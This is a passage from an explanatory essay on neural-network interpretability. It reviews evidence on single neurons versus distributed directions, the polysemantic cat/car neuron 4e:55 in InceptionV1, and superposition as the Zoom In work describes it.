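After the rotation, the first axis responds to both cats and cars instead of just one concept. The rotation loses no information, and the network's accuracy stays the same because the next layer can reverse the rotation before doing its usual calculation. If the neurons had been arbitrary directions to begin with, rotating them would not change how many concepts they matched.

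The rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the test on AlexNets trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and found a significant drop in both.

So neurons in this layer are special, at least as a group. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because a direction's top images can be coherent even if the direction matches no labelled concept well. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said their experience was consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did.

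The rotation test leaves plenty of room for mixed neurons. It shows that concepts line up with neurons far more often than chance would produce, which is compatible with many individual exceptions. It also can't be applied directly to fc6, where the turtle neuron is, because the overlap score needs a grid of activations and a fully connected layer has none. When a convolutional neuron scores low, the reason may be that it is mixed, or that it detects something Broden has no label for. (Researchers later extended the overlap score to combinations of labels joined by "and", "or" and "not".)

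### Concepts spread over several neurons

Comparing a neuron with random combinations of neurons is a weak test, because a neuron can match "dog" better than a random combination does and still match it much worse than a well-chosen one. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) therefore learned the combinations instead of using random ones. They reasoned that a layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network may need for a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be represented by patterns across several channels.

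For each Broden concept, Net2Vec trained a set of weights, one per channel, to predict which pixels belong to the concept from the channels' active regions. It compared the result with the best single channel for that concept. A second version of the task was only to tell whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The network was mainly AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

In the fifth layer, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of the concepts when marking pixels, and for 88.1% when judging whole images. Some of this is guaranteed, because a single channel is a combination in which all the other weights are zero. The exceptions were mostly very small objects, or concepts with very few example images, where the learned weights fitted the examples too closely. The number of useful channels is more informative. Performance at marking pixels peaked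 with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance at judging whole images stopped improving at about 50 channels for most types of concept, but at only about 15 for scenes.

Representing a typical object therefore takes more than one channel but not all 256. Single channels are still informative, since for about 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, the channels that matched the concept well on their own also tended to have large weights in the combination.

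Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the images that activate a neuron most strongly make it look better than it is. The best single channel for "dog" had no overlap with the dog in many photographs, often because it never became active enough to pass the threshold. When they sorted the images by how well the channel did and sampled evenly from worst to best, its active regions made sense only near the top of the ranking. The learned combination of channels marked dogs sensibly even in most of the low-scoring images. This fits the suggestion that the turtle neuron is part of a distributed representation.

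They also checked whether channels serve several concepts by counting how often each channel was the best single one for a concept. When marking pixels, about 15% of the channels in the first layer were the best choice for at least 20 concepts, while many channels in other layers weren't the best choice for any. But some sharing is unavoidable, because there were 682 concepts and only 256 channels in the fifth layer. The average channel there has to be the best one for 2.7 concepts, even if the network keeps the concepts as separate as it can.

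A channel shared by several concepts isn't necessarily polysemantic. Channel 66 in the fifth layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, and its active region covered their torsos. Fong and Vedaldi described it as selective for the torsos of pastoral animals, an abstraction that covers all three. Their count doesn't separate this channel from one that responds to sheep and motorcycles, so to tell the two apart, someone has to look at what the concepts have in common.

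### Removing neurons

The tests above concern what neurons respond to. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied whether the network's performance depends on them. If hard-to-read neurons are noise, removing one should reduce performance less than removing a neuron that responds mainly to one kind of input.

They measured how clear a neuron's preference is with a class selectivity index, adapted from neuroscience. They averaged the neuron's activation over the test images of each class, took the class with the highest average, and calculated

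selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is that highest average and μ_rest is the mean activation across all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron with an average of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small fully connected one trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. They ablated one neuron at a time (a whole channel in the convolutional networks), measured how much the network's error on the test set increased, and compared the increase with the neuron's selectivity index.

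Selective neurons mattered no more than the others. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean the more selective neuron always mattered more and 0 would mean no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the less selective channels tended to do more damage. This negative relationship came almost entirely from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. In the ImageNet network, there was also no sign that selective channels mattered more. DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, contrasted interpretable "cat neurons" with "confusing neurons" in a blog post about the study and reported that the network relied on both equally.

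This led Morcos and colleagues to suggest that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such neurons, or through feature visualization of single neurons, may be misleading. They based this partly on separate experiments in which they removed more and more neurons. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct data, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. They also found that batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each neuron's activations, made channels less selective and networks more robust to losing them.

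The result is useful evidence against the noise explanation, because neurons with no clear favourite class matter as much as the rest. But "confusing" in this experiment means "not selective for one class", which is a poor guide to which neurons are polysemantic. In a network with ten classes, a neuron might have an average activation of 3 for cats, 3 for cars and 0 for the other eight. The mean over the nine classes other than cats is 0.33, so the neuron scores (3 − 0.33)/(3 + 0.33), or 0.8. With 1,000 classes it would score 0.998, which counts as almost perfectly selective even though the neuron responds equally to two unrelated classes.

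Conversely, a neuron that detects only one feature can have low class selectivity. A neuron that detects only vertical edges, for example, has selectivity close to zero because edges occur in every class. Early layers contain many such neurons, and every class depends on them, which is probably why removing unselective channels was so damaging there. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and that their result might not hold for features. They did get a similar result when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also counts the information a neuron carries about several classes.

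### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that accuracy averaged over all categories hides what a neuron does. They removed neurons one at a time from AlexNet and an 18-layer network, using versions of each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories. They measured the loss of accuracy for each category.

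One neuron in the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Overall accuracy averages 365 categories, so a loss of 23 percentage points in one category lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall category by 50%. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron cut accuracy on at least one category by over 10%.

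The worst-hit of 365 categories will always show some loss of accuracy, even if only by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as Bau and colleagues. The worst losses were larger for neurons than for random directions, though overall accuracy barely differed. The categories that lost the most accuracy also made sense given what the removed neurons responded to, which chance wouldn't explain.

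Both sets of results can be right. Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing a more selective neuron reduces overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduces accuracy more on the worst-affected category. For example, removing a neuron that responds to beds greatly reduces accuracy on a few categories, whereas removing an edge detector slightly reduces accuracy on all of them.

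Zhou and colleagues also removed several neurons in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given category. Removing five neurons reduced accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. So a scene category depends heavily on a small group of neurons, which agrees fairly well with the 15 or so channels that Fong and Vedaldi needed to recognize scenes. Training affects how concentrated this dependence is. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the fifth layer, the largest drops in accuracy became much smaller and fewer neurons there matched a Broden concept.

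Measuring how much accuracy each category loses when a neuron is removed is a promising way to study mixed neurons, because it can show whether the network uses each facet. If removing the neuron that responds to dog faces and flowers lowers accuracy for both dog breeds and daisies, the network uses both responses. If accuracy falls only for dog breeds, the response to flowers may be a by-product that later layers don't use, or other neurons may make up for its loss. Zhou and colleagues didn't run this test on neurons known to be polysemantic.

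In one of their examples, removing a certain neuron from the ImageNet-trained AlexNet most harmed its recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. All three of these seemingly unrelated objects often carry lettering, and the neuron's top images showed trade signs on a white background. Ablation can show that a network uses a neuron for several classes, but it can't show whether the classes share a feature.

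Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, noted that ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, so they added a penalty for class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks didn't need selective neurons, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found, however, that selectivity is important during the first epochs, or passes through the training data. None of these experiments measured whether neurons were polysemantic.

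### Neurons and learned directions

More recent studies of vision networks have mostly compared neurons with directions learned from the activations instead of random directions. Neurons have done worse in these comparisons.

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, which are directions chosen to capture as much of the variation in activations as possible. In fc6, the turtle neuron's layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation, but it took 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons to account for as much. The way components are chosen guaranteed them some advantage, but a gap this large means that the activations of fc6 neurons are strongly correlated. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced accuracy more than removing the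 highest-variance neurons.

Dey and colleagues picked points across the activation range of each neuron or component and found image patches that produced activations close to each point. They showed 22 participants the patches in order of activation and in a shuffled order, and asked which sequence changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, with especially large differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. The test measures whether people can see a gradual change, so a component that runs smoothly from grass to sky would pass whether or not it corresponds to one concept.

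In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, with 481 participants, on the networks ResNet50 and VGG16. They selected 80 neurons from each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorization to the activations of the neuron's whole layer. This describes each image's activations as a sum of ten recurring patterns, called dictionary elements, with no negative amounts. They kept the element that was most often the strongest across the 300 images and compared it with the original neuron.

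Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or element and nine that didn't. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by noticing only that one group contained monkeys and the other didn't. Colin and colleagues reduced this problem in the later experiments by choosing contrasting images from the same or related categories, but they judged the fix only partly successful.

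| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images from related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images from related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, the second row implies that they saw it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with dictionary elements. Neurons are therefore far from meaningless, but a better direction is often available. People also did better with dictionary elements from deeper layers, while their results with neurons didn't improve significantly with depth. The elements influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the clearer images didn't come from directions that have no effect on those decisions.

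Colin and colleagues also measured how close the elements were to single neurons, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the layer) to 1 (just one neuron). The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, an element with equal weights on 100 of them and none on the others would score 0.40. ResNet50's lower score is consistent with superposition, as they say, but a network with plenty of neurons could also spread its features out in this way, and the experiment didn't count the features.

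These findings are for vision networks, and Arora and colleagues' results suggest that neurons compare better with learned features in language models. The comparison also does not quite explain mixed neurons. Each dictionary element came from images that activated a particular neuron, so it may well have isolated one of that neuron's facets. Colin and colleagues kept one of ten elements for each neuron, and determining whether the neuron was polysemantic would require checking whether the other nine were related to the first.

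## The neuron for cat faces and car fronts (2017 to 2020)

The standard example of a mixed neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 (4e:55). Mixed4e has 832 channels and is the seventh of the nine blocks that researchers usually treat as the network's layers. A mixed neuron was bound to stand out in InceptionV1 because the network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they used the network for that reason, and that they were still trying to find out why its neurons seemed so meaningful.

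### The diversity term

The neuron first appeared in *Feature Visualization* in November 2017, as an example of what a single optimized image can miss. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images together and used a "diversity term" to reward differences between them, which revealed that the neuron responded to both cat faces and car fronts.

They measured resemblance with Gram matrices, which they borrowed from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of a given painting. A Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels in a layer. For channels i and j the entry is

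Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions (x, y) of aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

where aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at that position in the image. The entry is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places. The matrix therefore records which features an image contains and which of them coincide, but not where in the image they are.

The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images:

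diversity = − sum over all pairs p ≠ q of (gₚ · g_q) / (‖gₚ‖ ‖g_q‖)

gₚ is the Gram matrix of image p written as one long list, and ‖gₚ‖ is the length of that list as a vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if no position is nonzero in both. It can't be negative, because ReLU activations never are. The sum counts each pair twice, so with four images the term runs from −12, when all four lists have the same proportions, to 0.

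In a layer with only two channels, one for whiskers and one for headlights, an image with whiskers in one place, at an activation of 2, has the list (4, 0, 0, 0). Moving the whiskers to another corner doesn't change the list, so two such images have a similarity of 1, which lowers the score by 2 points. An image with only headlights has the list (0, 0, 0, 4), and pairing it with a whiskers image doesn't lower the score. If a neuron responds equally to whiskers and headlights, the optimization gets the best score by drawing one image of each. If the neuron responds only to whiskers, drawing headlights would lower its activation, so both images will probably show whiskers unless the diversity term has a large weight.

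Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said that the term could take other forms and that they didn't yet understand the benefits of each.

### Balls, and a strange mixture

For unit 9 of the next layer, mixed5a, the diversity term produced several types of ball. They look quite different, but all are balls, so the neuron has several facets but one meaning. The images didn't separate the types as neatly as a person might want, with footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in another, because the term rewards any difference between Gram matrices, whether or not people care about it. Starting from real photographs avoids some of this problem, but the researchers thought it might be less useful for predicting what the network does with other kinds of data.

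The same procedure produced cats, foxes and cars for neuron 4e:55. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described it as one of the neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". They wrote that such examples suggest neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units, that is, the parts of a network that it makes sense to assign a meaning to.

The cautious wording is justified. One hand-picked neuron is enough to refute the claim that every neuron has a single meaning, but the article didn't count how many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It also didn't offer a better unit of analysis than the neuron. The researchers looked at combinations of neurons, including the random directions that Szegedy and colleagues had tried, but admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

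### Where the word comes from

In 2017 this kind of neuron had no name. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, including Olah and Schubert, came close to giving it one in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which again studied InceptionV1. They collected activations from a million images, averaged similar ones and drew each average with feature visualization to map what a layer represents. When they compared the parts of the map that support "snorkel" with those that support "scuba diver", they found that one of the "scuba diver" parts showed something round, shiny and metallic, and also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks.

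They called such detectors "multi-use" features, defined as those that react to very different concepts that look similar. Another responded to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. These features are combinations of neurons. The name implies that the two things share a detector because they look alike.

"Polysemantic" implies no such resemblance. Its earliest known written use for artificial neurons is in *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published on March 10, 2020. According to a note at the end, Olah had already presented the essay's ideas in a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualization and AI. He may have used the word there.

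The idea is much older than the word. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces discussion of mixed responses in biological neurons back to the 1960s. The word is a slightly awkward fit, because linguists use "polysemy" for related meanings. *Polysemia as a concept to understand the encoding of sensory information* (Ethier, Vaziri and Deschênes, 2025) defines it that way and gives "head" as an example. A closer comparison for 4e:55 would be "bat", which names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment.

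### Pure, multifaceted and polysemantic

The essay's glossary defines its terms using latent variables, which are underlying facts about a scene that determine its pixels, such as whether the scene contains a dog. A pure feature responds to only one latent variable. A multifaceted feature responds to several different cases, and it is polysemantic if those cases belong to unrelated latent variables. Olah and colleagues apply these terms to features in general, which they take to be directions, but often use them for single neurons.

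"Pure" and "multifaceted" are therefore not opposites:

| Neuron | Cases it responds to | What the cases have in common | Pure? | Multifaceted? | Polysemantic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curve detector | Curves at one orientation | They are the same case | Yes | No | No |
| The dog head detector | Heads facing left, heads facing right | Both are dog heads | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4e:55 | Cat faces, cat legs, fronts of cars | Nothing obvious | No | Yes | Yes |

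The dog head detector is what the glossary calls a "real" multifaceted feature. It is pose-invariant, meaning it responds to a dog's head whichever way the head is turned. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds it over four layers.

For three of those layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Each pathway has positive weights to its own next stage and negative weights to the other's, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. Some neurons in the pathways detect a head with a neck, and their weights are arranged in space so that they respond only when the head is on the correct side. In the last step, neurons that respond to either direction take input from both pathways. Their weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two cases, so that both snouts end up at the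 same point.

A simplified version needs only three neurons. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

either = max(0, left + right)

A left-facing head (l = 1, r = 0) gives left = 1, right = 0 and either = 1. A right-facing head also gives either = 1. If the evidence for both is equally strong at the same spot, the two cancel and the final neuron stays at 0. Olah and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds. They call the whole pattern "unioning over cases".

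They were somewhat surprised that training had found it. The network could have reached the same invariance by looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in no particular arrangement. (Some more direct connections do bypass the two pathways, so the real circuit is less tidy than the diagram.)

The circuit explains how one neuron can respond to two different-looking cases, but not what makes 4e:55 different. If a whisker detector and a bumper detector both have positive weights to 4e:55, that is also a union over cases. Someone who had never seen a dog and knew only the weights might find the two pathways for heads as arbitrary as the pairing of whiskers and bumpers.

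The difference should be clearer in the later layers. A neuron that helps to recognize dogs can use the dog head detector as it is, because the direction the head faces doesn't matter. A later neuron that uses 4e:55 to recognize cats also receives a high number whenever there is a car, so it needs other neurons to correct for this. Olah and colleagues call the later neurons that rely on an earlier one its clients. They used clients as evidence about curve detectors, which feed into neurons for circles and spirals, but reported no such analysis for 4e:55 in the essay.

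### Could cats and cars share something?

Olah and colleagues wrote that the neuron 4e:55 does not respond to a feature that cars and cat faces share. Their evidence was feature visualization, which produced images of cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle common feature.

This is decent evidence because the optimization starts from noise, so the whiskers can't be left over from a photograph. The images also show fur and polished metal, which makes it less likely that the neuron is just responding to a simple shared feature such as a pair of bright spots.

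But the argument has several gaps in its evidence. The same essay offers seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, including visualizations, dataset examples, artificial images of curves at many angles, rotated photographs, and a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand. The evidence for 4e:55 consists of visualizations and, in the 2017 article, some dataset examples.

The diversity term is another complication because it rewards images for being different. It therefore exaggerates the differences between the cat and the car and does nothing to bring out what they share. It can also introduce stray eyes, which are among the features 4e:55 supposedly responds to.

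The published descriptions of what the neuron responds to also changed. The 2017 description lists cats, foxes and cars, while the 2020 one omits foxes and adds cat legs. Both may be accurate but incomplete, since a neuron can have more facets than anyone lists. But the response to foxes suggests that "cat" is too narrow a label. If one of the facets is really "pointed furry face", the question becomes what such faces, rather than cats specifically, share with cars.

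Optimized images have a more basic limit, which applied to the turtle with goggles too. They show which details raise a neuron's activation, but not why the same neuron responds to all of them. Suppose an earlier cat face neuron and an earlier car front neuron both responded to a similar outline, and training strengthened their connections to 4e:55 for that reason. Optimizing an image for 4e:55 would still produce whiskers and chrome, because those activate the earlier neurons. The image would hardly show the outline, even though it was the reason 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and car fronts.

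AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a better test. If the neuron represented "sleekness", other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it. A researcher could generate many images that strongly activate the neuron and look for snakes and ferrets among them. According to the article, researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons and found only cats and cars. The article doesn't identify the experiments, and "only cats and cars" doesn't quite fit the foxes reported in 2017. The logic is sound, but each test of this kind rules out only one possible common property, in this case sleekness.

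Researchers can easily show that one detector responds to two concepts without testing whether a shared appearance is the reason, as an experiment with baseballs and sharks illustrates. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the result as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the network classified it as "baseball". They tried ten patches of this sort, each on 1,000 training images, and the network switched to the intended class in about two in five cases. This strongly supports the claim that one detector serves two concepts, but it doesn't show that the two look alike, because a detector that mixed baseballs and sharks for no reason would produce the same result. To test whether appearance matters, researchers would have to paste in a third object with the same look, such as a strip of white cloth with red zigzag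 stitching. The same kind of experiment would work on 4e:55, with plain shapes instead of the cloth.

The common property might also be one that nobody has thought of. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already suggested that networks might learn abstractions that seem alien to people. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example where the concept is unfamiliar only to the researcher, who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

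The visualizations make it unlikely that one simple visual property accounts for everything 4e:55 responds to, but a resemblance between cats and cars could still be why the neuron responds to both. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, has since come to believe this and thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

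Part of the disagreement is about the definition. In the 2020 glossary, a neuron is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated latent variables, so discovering a shared shape could mean that 4e:55 was never polysemantic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term for neurons responding to concepts that appear unrelated "from a human perspective". By that definition the neuron stays polysemantic whatever anyone finds, but calling it polysemantic no longer describes how the network works.

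### Twenty-five connections

The neuron mattered because Olah and colleagues wanted to do more than list what neurons respond to. They wanted to interpret circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. If one neuron detects wheels and a later one detects cars, a positive weight between them is easy to interpret as meaning that wheels are evidence for cars.

Mixed neurons make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately. Suppose 4e:55 has an activation of 3 and its weight to a later neuron is 2. This adds 6 to the later neuron's total, whether the activation came from whiskers or a bumper. The researcher can't tell from the weight whether the connection is for cats or cars. It may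 be useful for cats but unwanted for cars, with negative weights elsewhere cancelling the unwanted effect. The problem grows with depth, since a path through three such neurons has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible readings.

This is why the essay calls polysemantic neurons a major challenge for its programme. After thousands of hours studying neurons, the researchers still believed that the typical neuron is understandable, or that if it isn't, some other direction in the layer is. They also thought they could study mixed neurons to some extent by describing each case separately. But a few mixed neurons can make a circuit hard to read by obscuring the role of many clean ones.

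Twenty-five combinations is the worst case. Many of them will never matter, because most photographs that contain a cat or a car don't contain both. Usually only one of a neuron's meanings applies to a given image, and the researcher can often tell which by looking at the picture. But explaining what the weight does across all images requires considering all 25 combinations.

The objection had lasting influence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list neurons that respond to unrelated inputs as the first of three reasons why researchers moved away from studying neurons, and cite *Zoom In* for it. They then looked at what each neuron in a language model contributes to the output, instead of only what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts. One neuron that looks polysemantic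 from its inputs responds to two questions with the answer "John", one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote a Gospel. 4e:55 may not have an equally simple explanation, since it belongs to a different kind of network. But if a neuron has five kinds of input and only one kind of output, there are five connections to explain, instead of the 25 there would be with five kinds of output.

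Olah and colleagues hoped for one of two remedies. One was to "unfold" a trained network into a larger network in which each polysemantic neuron becomes several pure ones, much like the subunits in *DUNE*. For 4e:55, this could mean one neuron for cat faces, one for cat legs and one for car fronts. Researchers would first have to work out which features to separate, and the uncertainty about foxes shows that this isn't trivial even for the most famous example.

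The alternative was to train networks so that such neurons don't form. The essay linked this to existing research on disentangled representations, which tries to make a network store each underlying property separately. That research mostly dealt with properties known in advance, in networks that generate images. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that it also tends to assume few properties, usually far fewer than the network has dimensions. Its methods may not carry over, then, to a network with more features than neurons.

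When the essay appeared, one reader worried in an online discussion that researchers would learn to tell good stories about 95% of a network's weights while something important was in the remaining 5%. Another replied that once people understood what makes readable circuits arise, they could perhaps train networks to form them and raise the 95% to 99.9%.

How much accuracy a network would lose by keeping cats and cars in separate neurons depends on why neurons like 4e:55 form. If cats and cars share a neuron by accident, a network trained to separate them should classify images just as well. Olah and colleagues suspected that they share it because the network has too few neurons for its features, and attributed such neurons to superposition. In that case, forcing each neuron to respond to only one feature would leave some features with no neuron.

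## The car detector spread over dog neurons (2020)

Olah and colleagues took the idea of superposition from a circuit in the middle of InceptionV1. The circuit starts with a car-detecting neuron in layer mixed4c, the fifth of the network's nine blocks. This neuron receives input from earlier window and wheel detectors, with weights that depend on where in its patch of the picture those parts appear. Windows raise its total at the top of the patch and lower it at the bottom, while wheels do the opposite, so windows above wheels are evidence for a car.

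As far as anyone could tell, the car neuron was pure. In the next layer, mixed4d, the car feature spreads over several neurons that seem to be mainly for detecting other things, especially dogs. When a photograph shows a car, the car neuron's positive weights raise the activations of these dog neurons. One would expect mixed4d to have a car neuron of its own, perhaps a more discriminating one.

InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a block, so a later neuron that helps to recognize minivans can use the car detector in mixed4c only if mixed4d passes on its result in some form. A dedicated car neuron would be the simplest way to do this, but it would take up one of the layer's 528 channels, while spreading the car information over neurons that already respond to dogs takes up no extra channels.

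### Why the mixing looked deliberate

Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The circuit already had a separate neuron for cars in mixed4c, and the mixing came one layer later. The researchers contrasted this with a network in which detecting cars and detecting dogs are deeply intertwined, which would make mixed neurons hard to avoid. For example, the same early detectors for bright round spots might serve for both headlights and eyes, and training might never separate the two.

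"Deliberate" is figurative, since training only adjusts weights to reduce the error. Olah and colleagues believed that the arrangement frees neurons for more important tasks. They argued that a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. This is the compression explanation, and they named the phenomenon superposition.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated concepts, from superposition, which is one possible cause. Neurons can also mix concepts without any compression. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, many of the new axes mixed concepts, but the layer still held the same information in the same number of dimensions.

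### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A footnote to the essay gives the geometric reason that compression can work. Two directions are perpendicular if their dot product is zero, so a feature stored along one adds nothing to a measurement along the other. A layer of n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

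Suppose each feature activates ten of the 528 neurons in mixed4d, all equally. The overlap between two features, measured as the cosine of the angle between their directions, is then the number of neurons they share divided by ten. If no two features may share a neuron, the layer can hold 52 features. If two features may share up to three neurons, it can hold more than 75,000, because any set of ten neurons shares more than three with only about one in 76,000 possible sets. A layer twice as large, with twenty neurons per feature and up to six shared, can hold more than 50 million.

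These numbers show only that the directions exist. A later layer also has to tell the features apart, and a smaller example shows how it could.

Three neurons each hold one dog feature: a husky, a poodle and a beagle. The network also has to store a car, and it uses the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, which spreads the car equally over all three neurons. A car of strength 3 therefore adds 3/√3, or 1.73, to each activation. In the next layer, each of the four features has a reader, a neuron that takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, subtracts 2 and applies the ReLU. If a, b and c are the three activations, two of the readers are

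car reader = max(0, (a + b + c)/√3 − 2)

husky reader = max(0, a − 2)

The poodle and beagle readers do the same with b and c.

| Input, everything at strength 3 | Activations (a, b, c) | Car reader | Husky reader | Poodle reader | Beagle reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky and poodle | (3, 3, 0) | 1.46 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
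| Car and husky | (4.73, 1.73, 1.73) | 2.73 | 2.73 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, three neurons carry four features without confusion. Subtracting 2 is necessary because a lone husky would otherwise give the car reader 1.73, but it also means that the readers don't respond to anything weaker than 2. The scheme also fails for very strong inputs, since a husky stronger than about 3.46 activates the car reader by itself.

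When a picture contains a husky and a poodle but no car, the network still detects a car, with a reading of 1.46 compared with 1 for a real car. The error is less serious with a car and a husky, because the right two readers are active, though both readings are too high.

Features can share neurons with few errors only if they rarely occur together. If each kind of dog appears independently in 1% of photographs, two or more kinds appear together in about three photographs out of 10,000. If each appears in half of the photographs, two or more appear together in half of them.

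By this reasoning, dog neurons are a slightly odd place to store a car detector. Many dog neurons respond to parts such as snouts, ears and fur, so a single dog probably activates several at once, as in the third row. To avoid responding to many dog photographs, the car reader would also need negative weights to dog neurons that cars don't activate. Training could produce such a reader, but someone would have to find it in the network to confirm that it exists.

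### What the circuit left open

Olah and colleagues showed that the car feature spreads to dog neurons, but they did not identify a later neuron that recovers it. The dog neurons store the feature only if a later neuron can recover it. If none does, the weights from the car neuron to the dog neurons could be harmless leftovers that training had no reason to remove, or they could have some other use.

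The name "dog neuron" also depends on the images researchers used to identify these neurons. If the neurons really detect a property that dogs share with cars, the positive weights need no special explanation.

Many neurons in InceptionV1 receive their input through two convolutions in a row, with a ReLU between them. For these neurons, the essay gives a single set of weights, calculated by multiplying the two convolutions together and ignoring the ReLU. This simplification is sensible, but it can overstate a connection that the ReLU often blocks.

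Editing the network would have been a better test. According to the essay, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. If the dog neurons store the car feature, zeroing the weights from the car neuron to them should reduce accuracy on cars and hardly affect accuracy on dogs. That result would show that the network uses these connections, but not that a shortage of neurons caused them, which would require an estimate of how many features mixed4d has to carry.

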